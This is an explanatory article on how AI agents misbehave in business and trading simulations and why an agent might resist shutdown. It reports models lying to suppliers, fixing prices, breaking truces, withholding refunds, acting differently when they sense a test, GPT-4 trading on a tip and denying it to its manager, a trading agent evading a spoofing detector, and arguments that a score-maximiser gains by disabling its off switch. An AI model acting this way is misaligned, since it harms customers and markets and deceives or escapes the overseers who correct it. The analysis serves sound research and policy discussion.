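Besides price-fixing, the model planned to become a rival's wholesaler, "locking him into a dependent relationship", and then dictate that rival's retail prices. According to TechFeed, Opus 5 tried something similar in July. Without being told to go into wholesaling, it offered its competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. A rival that accepted would get cheaper stock but give up control of its own retail prices, its main means of competing.

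Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. It also broke 11 truces by Andon Labs' count, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. After abandoning one agreement with Kimi K3, Opus 5 kept quiet about it for a week, while both rivals undercut Kimi K3's prices.

The vending machine example shows why sellers are tempted to break a truce. Under the agreement, A and B each sell 45 drinks at a profit of $1.50 and make $67.50. If A quietly drops its price by 10 cents and everybody buys from the cheaper machine, A sells all 90 drinks at a profit of $1.40 and makes $126. A can do this until B notices, so A profits by not telling B. The economics of collusion covers how sellers keep a cartel together despite this temptation, sometimes without communicating.

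By September the pattern had changed again, and none of the models colluded in four Arena games between Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and rejected it every time. It kept lying to suppliers, though, so better behaviour towards competitors evidently doesn't guarantee better behaviour towards others.

### Customers and refunds

Customers have the least power in the simulation. A supplier can refuse to sell and a rival can cut its prices, but a customer with a faulty product can only send an email, and the agent loses nothing obvious by ignoring it.

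Opus 4.6 sometimes promised refunds but didn't pay them. In its review of the year, it listed refund avoidance among its successes and claimed to have saved hundreds of dollars. Opus 4.7 received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items and paid none, while GPT-5.5 received a similar number and paid them all. Fable 5 reasoned in one case that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation.

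According to TechFeed, Opus 5 stopped making false promises but mostly ignored the complaints. It refunded $8.54 in total across six Arena games. In one game, it reasoned that leaving the emails unanswered would save money and tokens (the units of text a model processes) and had no clear penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 over the same contest and won.

GPT-5.6 Sol paid about $109 a game in refunds and Opus 5 about $1.40, so refusing refunds saved Opus 5 roughly $108 a game, or 1.5% of its final balance. The true saving could be higher, because Opus 5 may have sold more faulty goods than its rival and owed more. Even so, it finished about $400 behind.

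### Does misconduct pay?

Some of the lies clearly worked. A fake quote that takes a quarter off the price of soda is worth a lot to a business that sells soda all year. Over whole runs, however, the models that lied to suppliers did no better than the ones that didn't:

| Model | Average balance when playing alone | Did Andon Labs find lies to suppliers? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No |
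| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | No |

The six models that lied averaged about $10,700, and the three that didn't averaged about $10,900. The comparison is crude, because all three honest models come from OpenAI and the models differ in many other ways. But it shows that an agent can do well at this task without lying.

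The differences between good and bad runs look fairly mundane. Andon Labs says the top models work steadily throughout the year and get low prices by negotiating persistently or looking for better suppliers. GPT-5.1, an older model, did badly because it trusted its suppliers too much, and once paid a company that had gone out of business.

Opus 4.8 made much less money than Opus 4.7, but for reasons other than its greater honesty. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership", and it often left its machine nearly empty. It also rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run. When Andon Labs had the model reason less before each step, its results improved considerably, probably because it then forgot less from earlier in the year.

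The Arena results show the same pattern until September. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 while refunding its customers and quoting real prices, although it joined some cartels in those games. In June it refused every cartel and again finished ahead of Fable 5, which had started them all and came last. One possible reason is that customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option, so two machines that agree to charge more lose their customers to a third that stays out.

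GPT-6 Sol then ended the run of honest winners. It was the first GPT model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers, and it won three of its four games, averaging $10,530 against $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. The other two models also lied to suppliers, so the contest doesn't show how an honest competitor would have fared.

### How far to trust the results

The samples are small. Andon Labs averages five or six solo runs per model, and an Arena contest consists of four to six games. Opus 5's record average beat Opus 4.7's by $245, but the leaderboard lists margins of error of about $2,100 and $1,200 for the two averages, so the gap is weak evidence that Opus 5 is better.

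Andon Labs cautioned against reading too much into five games and ran 24 more business simulations to compare Fable 5 with Opus 4.8. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of its 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least that wide would turn up about one time in ten, so the evidence that Fable 5 is worse is suggestive at best. There is much better evidence that both models form cartels, since each did so repeatedly.

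Incident counts are also hard to compare without knowing how many opportunities each model had. Opus 5's 11 broken truces partly reflect how many truces it made, since a model that makes none can't break any.

The instruction to do "whatever it takes" can't be the whole cause of the lying, because GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra did well in the same test without lying. An agent could read the instruction as permission to act dishonestly, just as an honest person can lie in a board game like Diplomacy without becoming a liar. But Diplomacy players all agree beforehand that lying is part of the game. Nobody told the vending agents that it was part of theirs, and their suppliers and customers hadn't agreed to it.

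The wording of the prompt probably makes some difference, though. In the Manager Coercion Benchmark, which tests AI systems that manage other AI systems, a clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst escalation in every model tested, according to TechRepublic. Running Vending-Bench with one added sentence against lying and price-fixing would help show how much of the misconduct comes from the prompt. A company deploying an agent would be sensible to include that sentence without waiting for such a test, but not to rely on it alone. Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later moved towards similar deals.

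The most serious doubt about Vending-Bench is that the models often detect that they are in a simulation. Fable 5 described customers as "part of the simulation", which suggests that it might have treated real ones better, and if so, the benchmark's results exaggerate the danger.

The same awareness can also make a model look better than it is. Opus 4.8 declined to join one cartel, calling it "risky and probably against the rules", and at other times it considered what punishments the designers might have programmed in. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had refused to collude, citing ethics and integrity. Andon Labs concluded that Opus 4.8 held back mainly to avoid the consequences. An agent like that might behave worse in a real business that nobody was monitoring.

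Fable 5 also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. If it had regarded everything in the simulation as harmless, it would have had no reason to refuse. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5's limits depend on how easy an act is to detect rather than how much harm it does. Outright fraud is easier to spot than a quiet understanding about prices.

Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs replies more generally that people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that AI models reliably do so. A model that mistook a real shop for a test would behave there as it does in tests. Trials in which agents ran real shops provide a more direct check, but there have been far fewer of them.

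Anthropic's own testing was more favourable to Opus 5. TechFeed reports that the company's release material, published five days before Andon Labs' Arena results, gave Opus 5 the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among Anthropic's recent models. Both findings could be right, because a model may be honest with the person it is talking to and still lie to a wholesaler in month seven of a price war, and a standard audit may not include any situation like that.

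### Training a model on what wins

The Vending-Bench models had finished training before they competed against their rivals. A developer could also train a model on the outcome of a contest, which would change its behavior beyond that one game.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had models write competing messages for simulated shoppers, voters and social media users. Each audience chose the messages it preferred, and the researchers trained the models towards those. They explicitly instructed the models to stay truthful. Even so, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. In the election, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation.

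This can happen without anyone wanting it. Suppose a model writes a plain and an exaggerated advert for each of 100 products, and shoppers prefer the exaggerated one 55 times. The winners include 55 exaggerated adverts and 45 plain ones, so a model trained on them learns to exaggerate a little more often. The model is still told to be truthful, but the training rewards whatever persuades the audience, including false claims that the audience doesn't recognise as false.

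Since the audiences were simulated, real shoppers might catch more of the false claims, or fewer. The increase in disinformation on social media may also look more dramatic than it is, because a small amount can almost triple and still be small. But companies already do something similar with human-written advertising when they try several versions and keep the one that sells best. A firm that did the same with its agent's messages, and used the best sellers as training data, would be repeating El and Zou's experiment on real customers.

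## Can trading and pricing agents rig a market without being told to?

The vending machine agents fixed prices by email, so anyone who read their messages could see the agreement. Sellers can also keep prices high without communicating if each expects a price cut to start a price war. Economists call this tacit collusion. In simulations, learning programs arrive at it by trial and error, and language models do so when their main instruction is to maximise profit.

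Agents can rig a market in other ways too. A simulated trading program learned to mislead other traders by placing orders and then cancelling them. In a test, GPT-4 traded on an inside tip and hid this from its manager. Most of this evidence comes from simulations. The main exception is pricing software, which researchers have studied with data from real petrol stations and online sellers.

### When a high price can last

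Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a day while both charge a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns 16 that day. The other cuts its price the next day, and from then on each earns 6 a day.

Whether cheating pays depends on the discount factor δ, here the weight of the next day's profit. Keeping the price high is worth 10 + 10δ + 10δ² and so on, which adds up to 10/(1−δ). Cheating is worth 16 once and then 6 a day. The high price lasts if

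$$\frac{10}{1-\delta}\ \ge\ 16+\frac{6\delta}{1-\delta}$$

Multiplying both sides by 1−δ gives 10 ≥ 16 − 10δ, so δ must be at least 0.6. In general, δ must be at least the gain from cheating once divided by the difference between the cheating profit and the competitive profit. Here that is (16 − 10)/(16 − 6) = 0.6.

| Discount factor | Value of keeping the price high | Value of cheating |
|---|---|---|
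| 0.5 | 20 | 22 |
| 0.6 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 70 |

Most businesses are patient enough. At an interest rate of 5% a year, the daily discount factor is above 0.999. Slow detection is a bigger obstacle to collusion. If the other seller takes two days to notice the cut, the cheat earns 16 twice and the threshold rises from 0.6 to about 0.77. Online sellers don't have this problem, because their programs can look up a competitor's price at any time.

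A two-day price war is enough to make cheating unprofitable for a patient seller, because it costs the seller nearly 8, more than the 6 gained by cheating. A one-day war costs only 4.

This shows only that high prices can last once both sellers expect punishment. Two programs that can't communicate would still have to reach that point.

### How learning programs get there

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether they do. They used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with an entry for every combination of situation and price, and each entry estimates the long-run profit from charging that price in that situation. After each period the program updates one entry:

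$$Q_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}+\alpha\left[\pi+\delta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here π is the profit the agent just made, and the last term is the best it expects from its new situation, s′. The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves toward the new estimate. If the old estimate is 100, the new estimate is 120 and α is 0.15, the entry becomes 103.

In the main experiment, two programs each chose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous period. They started by picking prices at random and gradually shifted to whichever price had the best entry. They had no information about the market and no instruction to collude.

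Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by the profit gain:

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^{N}}{\pi^{M}-\pi^{N}}$$

The profit gain places the average profit π̄ on a scale from the competitive profit π<sup>N</sup> (0%) to the profit under full collusion π<sup>M</sup> (100%). In the earlier example, sellers who averaged a profit of 9 would have a profit gain of (9 − 6)/(10 − 6), or 75%. The programs reached between 70% and 90%, depending on how fast they learned and how much they experimented.

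High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the programs might have learned badly and missed a chance to undercut each other. The researchers tested this by forcing one trained program to cut its price for a single period and observing how the other responded. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program dropped its price by about 13% in the next period, to roughly 1.54. Both then gradually returned to their earlier prices, in most cases within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the price cut reduced the discounted profits of the program that made it, typically by 3–4%.

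Two further checks support this reading. Programs without memory can't punish rivals, and their profit gain was small. Programs that gave little weight to future profits also priced more competitively, with a profit gain of 16% at a discount factor of 0.35. Up to 12 points of that gain could arise only because the 15 available prices didn't include the exact competitive one.

Adding competitors weakened the collusion but didn't end it. The profit gain fell from 85% with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four. In early laboratory experiments with people, tacit collusion was common between two sellers and almost unknown among four, although some later experiments found more of it.

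### Too slow for a real market?

The usual objection is that this takes far too long. With middling settings, the programs needed an average of 850,000 periods to settle into stable behaviour. That is 97 years for a shop that changes its price every hour, and more than a year and a half for one that changes it every minute. Experimenting with random prices for that long would lose the shop a lot of money. Calvano and colleagues accept that the time scale is an open issue, but point out that prices start rising long before the programs finish learning.

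Another objection is that the result depends on the algorithm. A Q-learner updates only its estimate for the price it charged. A program that also works out what the other prices would have earned learns more from each sale, and can detect sooner that undercutting would have been more profitable. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a study of collusion between different language models, earlier research found that this design choice determines whether prices end up competitive. Calvano's result therefore shows only that some learning programs collude.

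### Two routes to collusion among traders

Traders can also gain by holding back. Suppose several of them know that a share trading at $10 is worth $12. If they all buy heavily, the price jumps towards $12 and little profit is left. If they all buy a little at a time, they keep more of the difference, at the expense of whoever sells to them.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024) simulated AI traders with Q-learning and found two ways in which they sustained profits above the competitive level.

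One mechanism works like the petrol price war. When the price moves more than cautious trading would explain, the programs respond as if somebody had traded heavily, and trade heavily themselves for a while. This works only in a fairly calm market, because otherwise cheating can't be distinguished from ordinary noise.

The programs can also reach this outcome by another route, without punishing each other. In a noisy market, a program that tries a large trade sometimes loses money through bad luck. It then lowers its estimate of how profitable large trades are and stops making them, so it never learns that they were profitable on average. After a lucky large trade, the program keeps making large trades, and the results correct its estimate. Over time all the programs drift towards small trades, which increases profits for all of them.

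The difference matters for preventing collusion because better learning would remove the bias against large trades but would probably make the punishment strategy work better.

### Language models that avoid price wars

Language models are already trained, so the objection about speed mostly doesn't apply to them. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 into a market that closely follows Calvano's. Two agents set prices for 300 periods. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave itself notes for the next period. The agents couldn't send each other messages, and nobody told them their competitor was a program. Their top priority was to maximise long-run profit.

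The researchers ran two versions of the prompt 21 times each. The first added an instruction not to undermine profitability, and the second added that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Agents given either version set prices above the competitive level, but those given the first set clearly higher prices and earned close to monopoly profits. A manager reviewing either prompt would have no obvious reason to object.

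The agents' notes suggest part of the explanation. Some included plans, such as to avoid "drastic price drops" that could start a price war. To test whether these plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced the agent's notes with a sentence of this kind, and let the agent continue. The agent then charged substantially more than it had in the original run. But only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war by name, so there are probably other causes too.

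In theory, an impatient seller should be more willing to cheat. Fish and colleagues therefore changed the second prompt to say that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents wrote about price wars more often. This suggests that a general reminder of this kind won't bring prices down. The result doesn't refute the theory, since a seller with a discount factor of 0.95 also prefers earlier profit and can still gain from collusion.

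When the researchers gave the two agents different prompts, both still charged more than the competitive price. But the agent with the reminder about undercutting charged less than its rival and earned more. A firm might therefore switch to the more competitive prompt, which would limit the harm to customers, but it would have a reason to switch only if it compared prompts.

GPT-4 is an old model, so Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with the first prompt on GPT-5.2 in February 2026. The agents charged 1.79 on average, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. Their average profit gain was about 43% by Calvano's measure, well below GPT-4's with the same prompt but still far from competitive. A follow-up paper by the same researchers reports that Claude and Gemini models also tend to charge too much, to varying degrees.

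The effect also appeared in a simulated auction, where two GPT-4 agents repeatedly bid for an item that was worth the same to both. Full competition would push their bids up to the item's value and leave no profit. The agents made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value when their prompt mentioned that lower bids mean lower payments, but only 0.6% when it instead mentioned that higher bids win more often.

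Asking the model beforehand whether it will collude is no safeguard. When the researchers asked GPT-4 in ChatGPT whether its pricing help would lead to collusion, the reply was no, and it described price coordination as illegal and unethical. The model may well refuse to join a cartel described to it and still keep prices high when given only a table of past prices.

### Evidence from real sellers

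The best field evidence comes from a study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024). According to *Who Leads and Who Collects*, they found that where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software but not when only one had. This is consistent with tacit collusion, since a station can't keep the local price high alone. If the software merely forecast demand better, a single station using it should have gained too.

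However, the study can't show what the software did. The researchers could not inspect the programs and had to infer which stations had adopted them from changes in pricing. Stations also chose whether to adopt the software, so places where both stations did may have differed from other places in other ways.

Software can also raise prices without learning anything. If one shop's program simply matches any price cut within a minute, a competitor gains almost no customers by cutting, so it has little reason to do so. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites Brown and MacKay, who found that prices rise for all sellers when some adopt faster pricing technology than others, and Musolff, who found repricing patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion.

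There is good evidence from live markets that automated pricing can raise prices, but much less evidence that pricing programs in those markets taught themselves to collude. This question will matter more as firms hand pricing to language models. Fish and colleagues name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the companies that have recently adopted generative AI pricing tools.

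### Fake orders

Collusion takes at least two sellers, but a single trader can move a price by giving the others false information. In spoofing, a trader misleads others by placing orders it intends to cancel. This works because many traders watch the order book, the exchange's list of unfilled orders, and take a large number of buy orders as a sign that the price is about to rise.

Suppose an agent trades in a share with this order book:

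| Step | Highest bid | Shares that buyers want | Lowest offer | Shares on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $10.00 | 500 | $10.02 | 500 |
| The agent buys 200 shares at $10.02 | $10.00 | 500 | $10.03 | 300 |
| It bids for 5,000 more at $9.99 | $10.00 | 5,500 | $10.03 | 300 |
| Other traders react and raise their bids | $10.06 | 5,500 | $10.08 | 300 |

The agent now sells its 200 shares at $10.06, makes $8 and cancels its bid for 5,000. Without the fake bid it could only have sold at $10.00, for a loss of $4. The buyers paid a price raised by demand that didn't exist. The agent's main risk is that somebody sells to it at $9.99 before it cancels, leaving it with up to 5,000 unwanted shares.

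Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, used reinforcement learning to model what encourages traders to spoof. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, asked whether a program designed only to make money would start spoofing.

He built a simulated market with about a thousand traders, ten of which tried to predict price moves from the order book. He then added a Q-learning agent that could buy at once, place bids slightly below the market, refresh or cancel them, sell, or do nothing. Its reward was its trading profit minus a small fee for each request, and nothing in the reward referred to spoofing.

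Such an agent begins by acting at random. Now and then it happens to hold shares, place bids below the market and then sell at a better price than usual. This raises the table entry for placing bids while holding shares, so the agent does it more often, without needing any concept of deception.

To measure the result, Byrd trained a detector on the behaviour of a spoofing program he had written. The detector takes 20 orders and cancellations at a time and outputs a score from 0 to 1.

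| Agent | Average profit per day | Average detector score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest rule | $517 | 0.000 |
| Learner that can only buy at once, sell or wait | $405 | 0.000 |
| Fixed spoofing rule | $48,627 | 0.842 |
| Learner with all actions | $61,764 | 0.755 |
| The same learner, steered away from actions the detector flags | $21,871 | 0.043 |

The unrestricted learner made more profit than the spoofing rule Byrd had written by hand. Taking away its ability to place and cancel bids stopped the spoofing completely but also eliminated nearly all of the profit.

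Byrd concludes that the agent steered by the detector stays profitable without learning to spoof, but his figures leave some doubt. That agent still made about forty times as much as the honest ones, and the traders who rely on the order book lost about $84,000 a day on average, compared with less than $2,000 when the agent followed the honest rule. It may have found a legitimate strategy that the simpler agents couldn't carry out, or a form of manipulation that the detector doesn't recognise, which Byrd acknowledges his method couldn't inhibit.

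In an earlier study that Byrd describes, Wang and Wellman trained a spoofing program and a detector against each other, and the spoofer learned to disguise its orders as market making, the ordinary business of offering to buy and sell at the same time. A trading firm that used a detector's score as part of its agent's reward could likewise end up training the agent to evade the detector.

These results all come from simulations, and Byrd's simulation made spoofing fairly easy to discover. The agent had only six actions, two of which together make up most of a spoof, and the traders it fooled never learned to distrust the order book. Spoofing is harder in real markets, but it does work there. US regulators resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020 alone, one with a $920 million settlement. It is less clear whether the law would cover an agent that learned to spoof by itself, because the US definition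 depends on an intent to cancel the order.

More recent work focuses on controls. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes monitors beside each model, with further checks by the firm, the regulator and independent auditors. It includes a case study of spoofing that emerges among several trading agents. Monitoring by the regulator would help most with tacit collusion, since each firm sees only its own agent, and a steady high price doesn't look suspicious in isolation.

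### Trading on a tip and hiding it

Unlike a Q-learner that spoofs, a language model has usually read the rule against spoofing. It can break a rule it knows and then lie about it. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, demonstrated this with GPT-4 in 2023. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn describe the experiment in *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*.

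GPT-4 managed a share portfolio for an invented company in a simulated environment. The researchers put it under pressure. Its manager wrote that the company was doing badly and needed better results, and its search for promising trades failed. Then a colleague told it about an unannounced merger and mentioned that management would not approve of trading on such information.

Nobody had told GPT-4 to trade on inside information or to lie, but it made the trade in about three-quarters of the runs. In its reports to its manager, it usually left out the tip and gave another reason, such as market trends. In most of these cases, it also denied having known about the merger when the manager asked directly. Its private reasoning showed that it had used the tip and was choosing to conceal it.

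The researchers designed the scenario to bring out this behaviour, and GPT-4 made the illegal trade less often when it was under less pressure or had stricter instructions. The figure of three-quarters is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent at a real brokerage would do the same. The experiment is better evidence that a model trained to be honest can deceive the person it works for without being told to.

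The model is also long out of date. A low rate from a newer model in the same scenario would be hard to interpret, because descriptions of the scenario have been online since 2023 and the model could recognise the test. Newer models still break rules under similar pressure in other tests, such as the December 2025 benchmark of constraint violations.

The GPT-4 experiment suggests that supervisors should compare an agent's trades with the messages it received beforehand. The manager in the experiment relied on GPT-4's own account of its trades, which was false, but the tip was in the messages GPT-4 had received before it placed the order. A firm that keeps such messages can detect this kind of deception even if it has no access to the model's reasoning.

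## Why would an agent resist being switched off?

A manager who finds out that an agent has traded on a tip and lied about it will want to switch it off. The agent may have a reason to prevent this even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't work towards its goal while it is off.

Computer scientists and philosophers have debated this argument since at least 2008. For an agent that simply maximises a long-run score, the argument is arithmetic and hard to dispute. They disagree about how many real agents resemble that one. Researchers have proposed several kinds of agent that would accept shutdown, but each proposal leaves part of the problem unsolved.

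### Staying on as a means to an end

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with its final goal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain instrumental goals unless their designers counteracted them. His standard example, which he develops in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a robot that only wants to win chess games. The robot can't win games if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. If it expects one person to keep trying, it has a reason to kill that person, since nothing in its goal counts against murder.

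The same reasoning applies to resources. Money would buy the robot chess books and lessons, and extra computing power would improve its play, so it has reasons to rob banks and break into computers. A trading agent has a more direct reason to seek money, because more capital lets it make larger trades.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that some things improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He calls this instrumental convergence. He has reservations about Omohundro's word "drives" for these tendencies because it suggests an urge. People fill in tax returns to avoid trouble later, without having any urge to do so. Similarly, an agent could avoid shutdown because it would interfere with the agent's goals, without having any urge to survive.

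Bostrom's argument applies only to goals that extend some way into the future. It also doesn't always imply that an agent would protect a particular machine. A software agent that can copy itself may have little reason to protect one copy if another will carry on with the same goal. It has more reason to resist a change to the goal. The chess robot would resist its owner's attempt to make it play checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

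### A patrol robot's calculation

Suppose a robot patrols a warehouse for 100 steps and earns 1 point per step. At the start of each step, there is a 5% chance that an operator switches it off for good. The robot has a 0.95<sup>t</sup> chance of completing step t, so its expected score is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}0.95^{t}\approx 18.9$$

Now suppose the robot can disable its off switch before it sets out, for a penalty of 3 points. If it does, it completes the patrol and scores 97. A robot that maximises its score will disable the switch, and would do so for any penalty up to about 81 points. With a 3-point penalty, disabling the switch gives a higher score on average even if the chance of a shutdown at any time during the patrol is only about 6%.

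The result depends on the discount factor, the weight that the robot gives to later points.

| Discount factor | Expected value with the switch working | Value after paying 3 to disable it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | −1.0 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 7.0 |
| 1 | 18.9 | 97.0 |

A very short-sighted robot leaves its off switch alone. But a company that wants an agent to manage a pension or guard a building needs it to plan ahead, and planning ahead gives the agent a reason to disable the switch.

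The company could instead deduct points for disabling the switch. The deduction would have to exceed 78 points and cover every other way of preventing a shutdown, such as blocking the radio signal or locking the operator out of the control room.

### The drone that attacked its operator

In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force told a story about this problem at a conference in London. In the story, a simulated drone earned points for destroying enemy air defences, but a human operator made the final decision and sometimes told it not to attack. The drone killed the operator because the operator was keeping it from earning points. Its trainers then taught it that it would lose points for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to give it orders.

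None of this happened, even in a simulation. Hamilton later said he had misspoken and the story was a thought experiment. An Air Force spokesperson also called it a thought experiment and said the service had run no such simulation, as Demarest (2023) reported in *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*. Some outlets still present the simulation as real, including the Belarusian site CTV.by, whose article cites The Guardian by way of a Russian news agency and carries no correction.

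The story does show why penalties are a weak defence. The trainers penalised one way of silencing the operator, and the drone switched to another. But the story relies on a poorly designed score that gives the drone points for attacking targets against the operator's orders. If only approved attacks earned points, killing the operator would gain it nothing, though it might still try to get approval by misleading the operator about a target.

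### The power-seeking theorem

The chess robot and the drone are examples chosen to make the point. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a more general result. In its model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function gives each state a value. Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave.

Suppose an agent has to settle permanently in one of four states. One is shutdown, and the agent can reach the other three only by staying on. The states are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, in an unknown order. Shutdown is the best state in 6 of the 24 possible orders, and staying on is better in the other 18. If staying on let the agent choose among 99 states instead of three, shutdown would be best in only 1% of orders.

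Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its values among the states. They prove that at least as many of these versions favour avoiding shutdown as favour shutdown, which is the sense of "most" in their theorem. In Pac-Man, for example, running into a ghost ends the game, while staying alive leaves thousands of final outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even those unrelated to the game's normal score.

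They define the power of a state s as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the reward functions R that it might have:

$$\text{POWER}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\left[V^{*}_{R}(s)-R(s)\right]$$

Here V\*<sub>R</sub>(s) is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being there, because the agent can't influence it. The fraction, where γ is the discount factor, converts the total into an average per step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, because the agent has to accept that state's reward. A state where it can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

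The proof assumes that the agent knows which state it is in and follows an optimal policy, which real agents rarely do in complex environments. It also assumes that the options the agent gives up match some of those it keeps, apart from the names of the states. For the shutdown result, the agent must also maximise its average reward over an unlimited future, without discounting.

Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold more widely. They also conjecture that optimal agents that value the future highly would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

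### What the critics dispute

Counting reward functions shows what a typical one favours, but developers don't pick reward functions at random, as the philosopher David Thorstad emphasises. He mainly disputes the claim that AI agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, but several of his arguments also apply to whether an agent would resist being switched off.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines that he could either help an old lady across the street or rob her. He values helping her far more. If someone swapped the values he places on the two options, he would rob her, and if blackmail and murder were also options, most ways of reassigning his values would favour a crime. This doesn't make him likely to commit one, because his values weren't assigned at random. An AI agent's values aren't random either, since they come from training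 that developers designed, however imperfectly.

Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but say it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. The many cases of specification gaming support this by showing that developers often get objectives wrong, but they don't show that the errors usually favour staying on.

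Thorstad also challenges the counting of states more directly. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Designers could then solve the shutdown problem by adding more of these states. If this seems absurd because an intelligent agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then the number of states was never a good guide to its behaviour.

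This is a good objection to the counting argument, but the patrol robot's calculation doesn't involve counting states. However large Dreamland is, the robot earns no points there, so it still gains by disabling the switch.

Thorstad also argues that an agent may not do something just because it would help it reach its goals. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The patrol robot's only goal is to earn points, whereas language models learn a great deal about morality in training. When Thorstad gave GPT-4o the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, it refused to infect everyone with tumours to speed up research.

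This is weak evidence about how a model would act, however, as GPT-4's assurances about collusion showed.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random and asks which choices they make more likely. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's current desires, and give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources. For example, an agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery by stopping to gather resources.

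The bias towards later choices probably favours staying on in cases like the patrol, because shutdown would end all of the robot's choices. But Gallow calls an option favoured if it is more likely than it would be if all options were equally likely. With two options, a probability of 51% is enough, so this claim is much weaker than Omohundro's prediction that a chess robot will resist being switched off.

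The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that the convergence argument needs an account of what it means for an action to promote a goal, and that neither of the leading accounts supports its alarming conclusions. This is a problem for claims about intelligent agents in general. The argument about a maximiser like the patrol robot doesn't depend on such an account, because the robot only compares 97 with 18.9.

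According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Turner and Tadepalli extended the result in 2022 beyond optimal agents to a broad class of decision-makers that someone could redirect towards many different goals. But Turner has also argued that trained systems don't generally aim to maximise the reward used to train them. If he is right, even training with a reward function that favours staying on might produce an agent that doesn't try to stay on.

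The critics have therefore weakened the case for expecting resistance from an agent whose goals we don't know. Their arguments are much less reassuring for a company that has made a high long-term score its agent's only goal.

### An agent that is unsure what its principal wants

The patrol robot disables its switch partly because its score is fixed, so it gets no more information from an operator shutting it down than from a random power cut. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot that tries to do what a human wants but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot can act without giving her a chance to intervene, propose the action and let her decide whether to switch it off, or switch itself off.

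Suppose the robot believes that an action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −12 with probability 0.4, and that she knows which it is. Switching itself off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth

$$0.6\times 10-0.4\times 12=1.2$$

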